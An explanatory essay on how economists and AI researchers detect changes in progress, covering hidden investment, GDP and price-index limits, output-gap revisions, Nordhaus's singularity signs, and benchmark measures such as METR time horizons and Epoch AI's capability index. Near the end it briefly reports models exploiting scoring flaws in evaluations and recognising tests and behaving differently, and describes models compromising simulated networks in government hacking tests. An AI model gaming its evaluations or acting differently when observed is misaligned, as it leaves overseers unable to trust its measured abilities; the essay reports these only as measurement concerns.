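Here *η* is the share of total output that goes into intangible investment. Suppose *η* is 2%, and each year measured productivity grows by 1%, the capital stock by 3%, and intangible investment by 25% because a new technology is spreading. True productivity growth is then about 1.4%. If intangible investment later stops growing and the other figures stay the same, true productivity growth is about 0.9%, slightly below the measured 1%.

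The formula depends on the difference between two growth rates, so even a large amount of hidden investment causes little error if it is steady. For example, investors value a dollar of research and development at about two dollars, which suggests that each dollar comes with about another dollar of hidden capital. But companies have invested in research at a stable rate for decades, so the resulting error is small.

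For computers, however, earlier research had found that each dollar of hardware and software was associated with about $12 of a firm's stock-market value, with a standard error of $4. Syverson used $10 and calculated that productivity in 2016 was 3.7% higher than the official level because of hardware, and 12.4% higher because of software. These gains had accumulated over almost 50 years. The estimates also rely on stock-market values, which may be high because of monopoly profits or overexcited investors.

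Syverson doesn't attribute the slowdown in productivity growth that most rich countries saw after 2004 to hidden investment. For that explanation to work, official statistics would have had to start understating growth by more at around that date, and they didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in between, and on Syverson's figures the corrected slowdown is larger than the official one.

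In 2022, Syverson illustrated this for AI using Australian figures. Companies there were investing about $1.9 billion a year in AI, and if each dollar came with $5 of hidden investment, true GDP was about 0.4% higher than the official figure. I doubt the five-to-one ratio holds in the data-centre boom. If AI investment reached 1% of GDP, firms would have to be investing another 5% of GDP in reorganising themselves, but the Federal Reserve economists found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

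A more general problem with delay as an explanation is that electricity and computers are famous because they eventually raised productivity. A technology that was never going to raise it would also show weak productivity for its first thirty years, so weak productivity alone isn't a sign that a boom is coming.

### The price of light

Statistics can also miss gains that people already enjoy. To measure how much output has grown, statisticians have to remove the effect of changing prices, which is hard when the products themselves change. The economist William Nordhaus chose to study light because people have always bought it and it has never changed.

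An old 60-watt bulb gives off a thousand lumen-hours of light in about 70 minutes. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports Nordhaus's estimate that people in the Stone Age worked 58 hours for that much light, mostly gathering wood. A whale-wax candle gave about 0.1 lumens per watt, the electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68.

A conventional price index follows the price of candles, then gas, then electricity. When a household switches from gas lamps to bulbs, its light costs much less, but the index doesn't move because no single product has become cheaper. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) finds that conventional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or a bit under 4% a year over 190 years.

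Light is an extreme case, so the factor of 900 doesn't apply to economic growth as a whole. But better price indexes wouldn't solve the whole problem, because real GDP gives little weight to things that have become very cheap.

A hypothetical economy spends half its income on computing and half on haircuts. Computing output then rises 100-fold, its price falls by 99%, and the number of haircuts stays the same. Total output has grown about 50-fold at the old prices but only doubled at the new ones. American statisticians avoid choosing between the two by updating the prices every year and chaining the results. If people kept spending half their income on computing throughout, chained growth would be tenfold. It would be lower if computing's share of spending shrank as its price fell.

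Something similar happened with light in Britain. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and the average person used 6,500 times as much. GDP per head rose 15-fold over the same period. If light had made up just 1% of the economy in 1800, the increase in lighting alone, valued at 1800 prices, would have made the economy 65 times larger. Historians of British growth had the same problem with the weights given to cotton and iron.

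I wouldn't call the low weight a mistake, because a price shows roughly what people would give for a little more of something, and people with electric light would give very little for another hour. But GDP leaves out how much they would mind losing all of it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tries to measure this for AI by asking users how much money they would accept to give it up. It estimates that the total benefit to consumers grew between July 2025 and March 2026, largely because individual users valued AI more. Over the next four months, the average user's valuation fell slightly. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but they can reflect the value of a free chatbot, which GDP mostly omits.

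If AI makes some kinds of work almost free, GDP will increasingly consist of whatever AI hasn't made cheap. GDP can therefore change smoothly even when AI's capabilities jump suddenly.

### Trends look different later

Even if the gains are real and statisticians count them properly, economists still have to notice them. Statistical offices publish early estimates from incomplete data and revise them as tax records and fuller surveys come in, but these revisions are not the main obstacle to noticing the gains.

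The best evidence is on the output gap, which is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Central banks use it when setting interest rates. To estimate it, economists have to separate the trend in output from temporary swings, as they do when looking for a change in productivity growth. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared the estimates economists would have made at the time with those they would make later. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and the errors were persistent. If an economy was first estimated to be 2% below its potential, a correction of two percentage points was not unusual, so the economy might have been at its potential or 4% below it.

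Most of the revision to estimates of the output gap came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, and less came from revised data. To estimate the trend in 1995, an economist today can use the years before and after it. An economist in 1995 had only the earlier years, and couldn't tell whether a weak year was a brief dip or the start of a slump. Better data collection can't fix that. A later study, *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, examined whether the central bank's own estimates had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. The estimates no longer had their earlier bias, but the revisions were still as large as the gap itself.

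As a result, economists recognised the big turning points in productivity years late. They now usually date the American slowdown to about 1973, but for much of that decade they could reasonably blame recessions and expensive oil. The revival came in about 1995, yet Triplett was still reviewing explanations for the missing productivity in March 1999. David and Wright, in an essay published in 2003 but presumably begun some years earlier, described faster growth from computers as still to come, writing of its "portents". Economists took even longer to recognise the surge of the 1920s. John Kendrick's statistics made it plain in 1961, but David and Wright complain that economists and historians went on overlooking it.

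### Nordhaus looks for a singularity

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus asked whether information technology and AI might push the economy past a boundary after which growth would keep getting faster. He called this an economic singularity and proposed six signs of its approach.

Machines should be able to replace workers easily enough that a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Productivity growth should rise. Capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners rather than workers, should also rise and eventually approach 100%. The amount of capital per unit of output should increase, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital. The amount of productivity growth missing from the official accounts should also increase.

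He concluded that the singularity was "not near". A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports his conclusion as no singularity before 2100, and notes that productivity growth was slowing, although the theory required it to rise.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks this monthly in its Transformation Tracker. It uses three of the six signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops two because nobody can measure them regularly, and the sixth, capital per unit of output, because it might move either way. The ratio could rise if data centres are built before they produce much, but it should fall once machines do most of the work and each unit of capital produces more. Electrification supports the lab's caution, since the ratio rose for years in factories before falling sharply in the 1920s.

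The lab fills the gaps with output growth, interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product, such as a phone, that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labour.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, starting in most cases in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the series usually departs from it. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019 and grades the indicator by where the actual figure, averaged over a year, falls among them. A figure at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence *against* a transformation. Between the 20th and 80th it is neutral, from the 80th to the 95th it is mild evidence in favour, and from the 95th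 up it is strong evidence in favour.

The simulated paths stay centred on the old trend's level in 2010 instead of continuing the trend. Suppose capital's share of income had risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since the 1990s, reaching 38% in 2010, and usually strayed from its trend by about one point. If that trend continued unchanged, the share would be 41.2% in 2026. But the tracker would compare it with paths centred on 38%, only one in twenty of which would exceed about 39.6%, and so would report strong evidence of transformation. The lab chose this method deliberately, to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is defensible for judging whether the economy is moving toward full automation, but it is a poor way to find out whether AI has changed anything lately.

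### Twelve readings

These were the lab's grades on July 1, 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence | What the series was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real interest rate (10-year) | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
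| Capital share of income | Strong | Continuing a long rise |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
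| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Continuing a long rise |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Six of the twelve indicators show at least mild evidence, and none points the other way. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, we would expect about 2.4 to show at least mild evidence by chance, and about as many to show contrary evidence. So something has changed, but the indicators overlap heavily, and showing a change since 2010 is far from showing that AI is transforming the economy.

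The two strong readings are the least informative about AI. Both series were rising well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and both are rated strong because they kept rising. Economists have attributed the rise in the capital share to factors including trade, weaker unions and the market power of large firms, all of which are still present.

Information equipment is more relevant because it should include spending on AI data centres. But its share fell from 2000 until 2015 and began to recover years before the AI boom. It has only returned to its level around the time of the dot-com bubble, which produced no explosive growth. Electricity generation could be rising because of data centres, electric cars or hot summers.

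Real interest rates moved from neutral in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's earlier readings to mild, the only grade that changed. In theory, people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Government deficits also push rates up. The advantage of interest rates over everything else in the table is that they can move before output does, if investors see the boom coming. But investors may not be able to see it, and Adam Smith was wrong when he used interest rates to judge how much growth was left.

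The remaining three, output and the two measures of productivity, are all neutral. They come closest to what most people mean by an economic transformation.

### Could AI run far ahead of GDP?

Some people who expect AI to change the world quickly still expect GDP to hardly move until late in the transition. They think the early part would happen inside a few AI companies, as models help to build better models.

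National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If a laboratory's own models let its researchers work twice as fast on the same budget, recorded investment doesn't change. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could therefore be real and still leave no direct trace in GDP.

AI sales count toward GDP, but they start small. Suppose AI services make up 0.2% of an economy and triple every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. They add 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year, well within the normal range of error, then 1.2 points in the second year and 3.6 in the third. The effect on growth would go from undetectable to unmistakable in about two years, and economists would need some of that time to be sure of it.

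The reply is that a change which never reaches output isn't an economic transformation, however remarkable the technology. I think this is right by definition, and it is a useful check on people who treat every flat statistic as a sign of a coming boom. The lab is careful to say that effects should "ultimately" become visible in these measures. But the objection is that the effects will reach output late and then very fast, and the definition doesn't address timing. Very capable AI could also be important in ways that don't show up in GDP. For example, a model that could break into a power grid would matter even if it had not yet earned any revenue.

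Narrower statistics may show a change earlier. Using payroll records from 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release, while in the least exposed it grew by 2.0%. The gap was much smaller among workers of all ages, whose employment grew by 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The younger group held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a sharp fall in its employment barely changes the total. But the cause is also harder to identify in narrower statistics. The lab cites one study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and another from Denmark in which the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

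The neutral readings do rule out very large effects. If AI had already doubled the output of the American economy, or added several percentage points to its growth for a few years running, the statistics would have shown it, even with hidden investment, late revisions and unmeasured price falls like that of light. The readings can't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percent a year, and they put no upper limit on what the models inside AI companies can do.

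## How soon can a change of pace be told from noise?

AI test scores arrive much sooner than economic statistics. METR can measure a new model's time horizon in as little as a week or two, while economists took years to recognise the big turning points in productivity. But the latest results are as hard to interpret in AI as in economics. Every score depends partly on luck, so after a few fast months observers can't immediately tell whether progress has sped up or a couple of models did unusually well. They would have this problem even with a perfect measure of what AI can do, so for simplicity we can assume for now that they have one.

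### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

These are the formulas for exponential growth and for the simplest S-curve, which mathematicians call a logistic curve:

exponential: *L* = *L*₀ × e^(*rt*)

S-curve: *L* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*L*₀ − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Here *L*₀ is the starting level and *t* is the time since the start. As before, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the final level, or ceiling. While the level is far below the ceiling, the 1 at the start of the S-curve's denominator is tiny compared with the term after it. Without that 1, *K* almost cancels out and the formula is nearly exponential. Early data therefore contain hardly any information about the ceiling.

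The following table shows three invented technologies that start at a level of 1 and at first double every six months.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

Suppose observers have four years of data, and any measurement may be off by 25% in either direction. One ceiling is ten times the other, but the two curves differ by only 6% in year 3 and 22% in year 4, which is less than the noise. METR (2026) puts the error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. With errors that large, even the year-5 readings of 506 and 929 would be hard to tell apart, and by then one technology is already halfway to its ceiling. (Several readings are better than one, and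 the errors are somewhat smaller when METR compares models with each other.)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says one reason for not fitting an S-curve is that METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. In the invented example, someone who knew the starting level and the initial growth rate exactly would infer a ceiling of 1,000 from a year-4 reading of 204, about 2,300 from a reading of 230, about 10,600 from 250, and no ceiling at all from 256.

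*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data and predicts a plateau soon. It treats reasoning, the ability of newer models to work through a problem at length before answering, as a separate technology with its own S-curve. But the paper acknowledges that its model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, so the forecast depends on that assumption. An exponential model has the opposite weakness, because it can't predict a plateau at all.

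METR's data don't show whether the time horizon is growing faster than exponentially. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four curves to the data, including steady exponential growth, a curve that keeps getting steeper and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well. With exponential growth, the time horizon would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With one of the steepening curves, it could get there as early as July 2028.

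### How many models it takes

Noticing a change in the rate should be easier than finding a ceiling, because it only requires data about the past. Analysts usually draw the straight line that best fits the scores and take its slope as the rate. The slope's standard error, which is roughly how far noise typically pushes it from the true value, is

standard error = *σ* / √Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *σ* is the noise (how far scores typically fall from the line), *tᵢ* is the release date of each model and *t̄* is the average date. By convention, a difference of more than two standard errors counts as real, since noise alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

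Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, with noise of 2 points and a new model every two months. The pace then doubles to 28 points a year. The release dates of the next four models are 1 or 3 months from their average date, so the squared distances, in years, add up to 0.139. Dividing the noise of 2 points by the square root of that sum, 0.373, gives a standard error of 5.4 points a year for the slope. The slope has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the standard error.

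| Models since the change | Standard error of the slope | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A doubling therefore takes about four models to detect, or eight months if the first arrives two months after the change. A rise of one fifth, from 14 points a year to 16.8, takes about ten models, or twenty months. More frequent releases would help less than waiting longer. Doubling the number of models in the same period cuts the standard error by a factor of about 1.4, while waiting twice as long at the same release rate cuts it by a factor of about 2.8.

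These figures are optimistic, because noise can hide a real change as well as look like one. With ten models, a true rise of one fifth would pass the test only about 55% of the time. With 13, it would pass nearly 90% of the time. The example also treats the old slope as known. If analysts had to estimate it from ten earlier models, they would need 21 new ones, or three and a half years, to detect a rise of one fifth. They would still need only four to detect a doubling.

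Real indices may be less noisy than this one. The record-setting models in Epoch AI's data since September 2024 typically lie a little over one point from their trend line. With that little noise and a known old slope, a one-fifth rise in the slope would show after seven models instead of ten.

### What makes the wait longer

In the example, the analysts know when the pace changed. In practice, they usually pick the date that makes the break clearest in the data, and noise nearly always makes some date look like a break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which introduced the method behind the ECI, shows how much this choice matters. The researchers simulated test scores and had a program choose the break date and raise an alarm if the slope afterwards was steep enough compared with the slope before.

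With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, partly because the simulations had dozens of models a year. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Suppose progress speeds up in one of every ten periods that analysts check, and the program detects every speedup. In 100 periods, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide what to investigate further.

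The choice of starting year has a large effect too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update published in January with more and longer tasks, gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

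If growth really is speeding up, the later starting years give a better picture of the current pace. But they also leave fewer models to estimate it from, and somebody who wants a steep line can choose the year that produces one. The table also shows how much the tasks matter. The new ones lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend became steeper without any of those models changing. (The results since 2019 barely moved because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.)

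A baseline that keeps moving can hide a speed-up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares leading AI companies' safety rules, some of which apply when progress reaches a multiple of its earlier trend. It recommends measuring that trend over a fixed period. If the pace rose by 30% every year, it would more than double in three years, but anyone who compared each year only with the year before would never see a doubling.

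Analysts often count only models that set a record when they came out. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend, but it discards most of the data. Epoch AI's first study of acceleration covered 149 models, of which only 17 had set records. Record-setters are also more likely than other models to have had a lucky score. If companies switch from occasional large releases to small monthly ones, progress can seem to speed up in the public record even when the research is no faster.

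One company's catching up can also be mistaken for a speedup across the industry. If the leaders gain 14 points a year and a company 10 points behind draws level with them in a year, it gains 24 points. That is about 70% faster than the leaders, whose own pace hasn't changed.

An error in the newest model's score can distort the estimated slope because scores at the ends of a line affect its slope most. In the invented index, if the last of four models scores 4 points too high, the estimated slope rises by 7.2 points a year, half of what a true doubling would add. If it is the last of ten, the slope rises by only 1.3. So a new model that prompts people to check the trend is most likely to mislead them if they look only at the latest few releases.

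In the eight months it takes to detect a doubling of the pace, the invented index gains about 19 points, which would have taken 16 months at the old pace. If AI is also speeding up AI research, the pace may have changed again by then, and a single line fitted to all the new models would average the different paces. People who have to act before the eight months are up will have to accept more false alarms.

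### The speed-up of 2024

The best public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It looked at four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons at 50% success, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. (They put the time horizons on a logarithmic scale first, so a straight line there means steady exponential growth.)

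They then judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. They fitted each curve to only the earliest models, checked it against later models, then added another model and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit all the noise in past data and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest predicted them best. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, though, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

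Epoch AI's earlier study used only the ECI and looked for a single change in its rate of growth. In the best fit, the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on April 8, 2024. The 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. With data up to December 2025, the researchers could therefore be fairly confident that progress had sped up, but they could only place the change within a window of about 17 months.

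That date seems a little early if reasoning models caused the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's time horizons seem to start rising faster around February or March 2024, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which it counts as the first reasoning model, came out in September. The shape of the fitted line may explain part of the gap. In Epoch AI's latest estimate, based on data from September 2026, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and other models 6. The line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the other line in September 2024, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. The earlier study fitted a single line that could bend but not jump, so the line may have had to turn upward early to reach the higher level in time.

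The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on work of that kind. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. The finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

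Other people have read METR's chart the same way. *METR Time Horizons* combined the trends for recent models and estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on trial-and-error training.

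The ECI and the time horizons both sped up in 2024, but they may not confirm each other. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that they may share a measurement error, because existing models influence the people who make benchmarks.

The speed-up in METR's chart doesn't seem to result from the chart's uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's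 published trend almost exactly.

### Was there another in early 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5. Two months later it released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Todd reviewed the evidence that spring and concluded that it was too early to say whether a new acceleration had begun.

The measures gave conflicting results. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch AI's scale found it roughly on trend. Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for the length of tasks that models complete half the time, but on or slightly below the trend for tasks they complete 80% of the time. Todd expected Mythos to have a time horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than the longest task in METR's collection, one that took people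 30 hours.

Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's results. The first was that they were a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up. The second was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring future progress forward without permanently speeding it up. The third was that models were learning general skills that let them handle ever longer tasks, and the fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to matter. Todd found the first two most plausible. He thought AI had made researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive but overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which was too little to explain the jump.

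He suggested watching where Mythos landed on METR's chart and whether the next big releases beat the ECI trend. METR added an early version of Mythos in May but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the chart was least reliable in the range he needed.

The ECI has done better. A straight line through the reasoning models that set records up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for late April, when GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7, and 161.1 for early June, when Claude Fable 5 set one of 162.5. Noise could explain both differences. No later model in Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August, beat Claude Fable 5, although the trend had reached 164.5 by then. That doesn't show a slowdown, since more than three months passed without a record in early 2025. Someone could have seen a speed-up in April or a slowdown in August, but there wasn't enough data to show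 either.

A narrower measure did change in the same period. *TasteVal* (2026), published in October, compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the judgement that goes into scientific experiments. Its main score had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). That interval allows for uncertainty about when the break happened, and treating the date as known would narrow it to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The score also began to rise faster relative to the ECI, so general progress can't account for the whole change. A speed-up in this one skill could easily go unnoticed in an index that averages dozens of tests, even though AI companies need that skill to build better models.

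## What do AI benchmarks measure, and what happens when models outgrow them?

However long observers wait, they can detect a change of pace only if their measure still works, and AI benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Saturated benchmarks can't distinguish between the strongest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that benchmarks also can't distinguish between the weakest, since a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the range where benchmarks can tell them apart.

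### From near zero to near full marks

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, followed a fairly typical path for a benchmark. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% on average. In Epoch AI's data, scores rose from 35% for Claude 2 (released in July 2023) to 47% for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 60% for o1-mini (September 2024) and 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025). The test was useful for about two years, and about half of the rise came in the last ten months.

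Humanity's Last Exam is a harder benchmark, with questions written by experts from over 100 fields. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Leading models reached about 25% later that year, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model had access to tools, which may account for part of the rise. Models can probably improve by less than the remaining 26 points, because some of the official answers in a large set of expert questions are usually wrong.

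Tests of hacking have gone the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated computer networks and measures whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 could soon complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On December 1 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened that network and had not planted a way in. (Nobody was defending it, though, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.)

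About eight months passed between the first success on the small network and full marks on the hardest one. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten the hardest network, so OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding, with almost no time in the middle range where the test could have measured how much better each new model was. The result shows that the Astra models can break into a network of that kind, but it doesn't show what else they could break into.

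### Linking one test to the next

Replacing a saturated benchmark interrupts the record of progress. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the original exam, but nobody can tell from these two scores how far apart the models are, because they took different versions of the test.

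A capability index links scores on an outgrown benchmark to scores on its replacement by using models that took both tests. The method comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the theory's simplest form, the odds of a right answer depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

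Suppose Model A took only an easy test and scored 50%. Model B scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on a hard one. Model C took only the hard test and scored 50%. B's odds of a right answer were 9 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 9 on the hard one, so its odds were 81 times lower on the hard test. The method assumes that this ratio holds for every model. A and C each had odds of 1 to 1 on the test they took, so A's odds on the hard test would be 1 to 81, or about 1%, and C's odds on the easy test would be 81 to 1, or about 99%.

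| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Index (logarithm of the odds on the easy test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% (predicted) | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| C | 99% (predicted) | 50% | 4.4 |

Three successive models that are equally spaced on the index score 50%, 90% and 99% on the easy test and 1%, 10% and 50% on the hard one. Somebody who had only the easy test would conclude that progress was slowing down, while the hard test alone would suggest that it was speeding up.

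A real index fits dozens of tests and many models at once, so it doesn't depend on a single model like B. But it still needs some models that took several tests, and errors in their scores affect other models' index values. If B's makers had trained it specially for the hard test and it scored 20% instead of 10%, the hard test would seem only 36 times as hard as the easy one. C's index would fall from 4.4 to 3.6, although C hadn't changed.

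The equal steps also come partly from the choice of formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. If we stretched the upper half of the scale so that the step from B to C was twice as long as the step from A to B, and adjusted the formula to match, it would predict exactly the same test scores. Giving C the easy test would check the predicted 99%, but not which spacing is right. This is a serious problem for measuring acceleration, which depends on the spacing. It matters less for comparing models, since every version of the scale puts A, B and C in the same order.

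### Training for the test

Benchmarks can also lose construct validity, meaning they stop measuring what people take them to measure, well before they saturate. A chemistry exam has construct validity if high scores go to people who know chemistry, and loses it if the answers leak.

With AI models, leaks are called contamination. If a model's training data includes a published benchmark's questions or answers, the model can recall an answer it should have had to work out. Some test-makers keep their tasks private for this reason. METR runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that won't retain the data.

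Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar problems, which is legitimate if the skill carries over to other work. Tasks that a computer can mark make the most convenient benchmarks, and they are also the easiest to train for. Bengio and colleagues say that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. The model has then improved at the kind of problem being tested, but readers who take its score as a sign of general ability will expect too much.

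Models can also sometimes recognise a test as a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### Human hours as a yardstick

METR's time horizon expresses task difficulty in human working time, which is easier to interpret than points on an index. To measure that time, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

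Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

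Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use a computer and work through a task in many steps. Staff test this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run it six times on each task in the main collection. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

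ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and *p* is the model's chance of success, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is its odds of success. The constants *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the time, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same proportion.

Claude Opus 4.5's two original horizons, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, are enough to draw its whole curve of success rate against task length. Going from an 80% chance of success to a 50% chance lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to 1 to 1. The odds therefore fell by a factor of 4 as the tasks became 10.7 times longer, or about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling cut the odds by about a third.

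| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 24 hours | 0.39 to 1 | 28% |

People who need reliable work might prefer a 99% horizon. On this curve it would be about seven seconds, but that estimate is nearly worthless because it extrapolates far beyond most of the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

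A model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore learns rather little from the horizon about whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour task.

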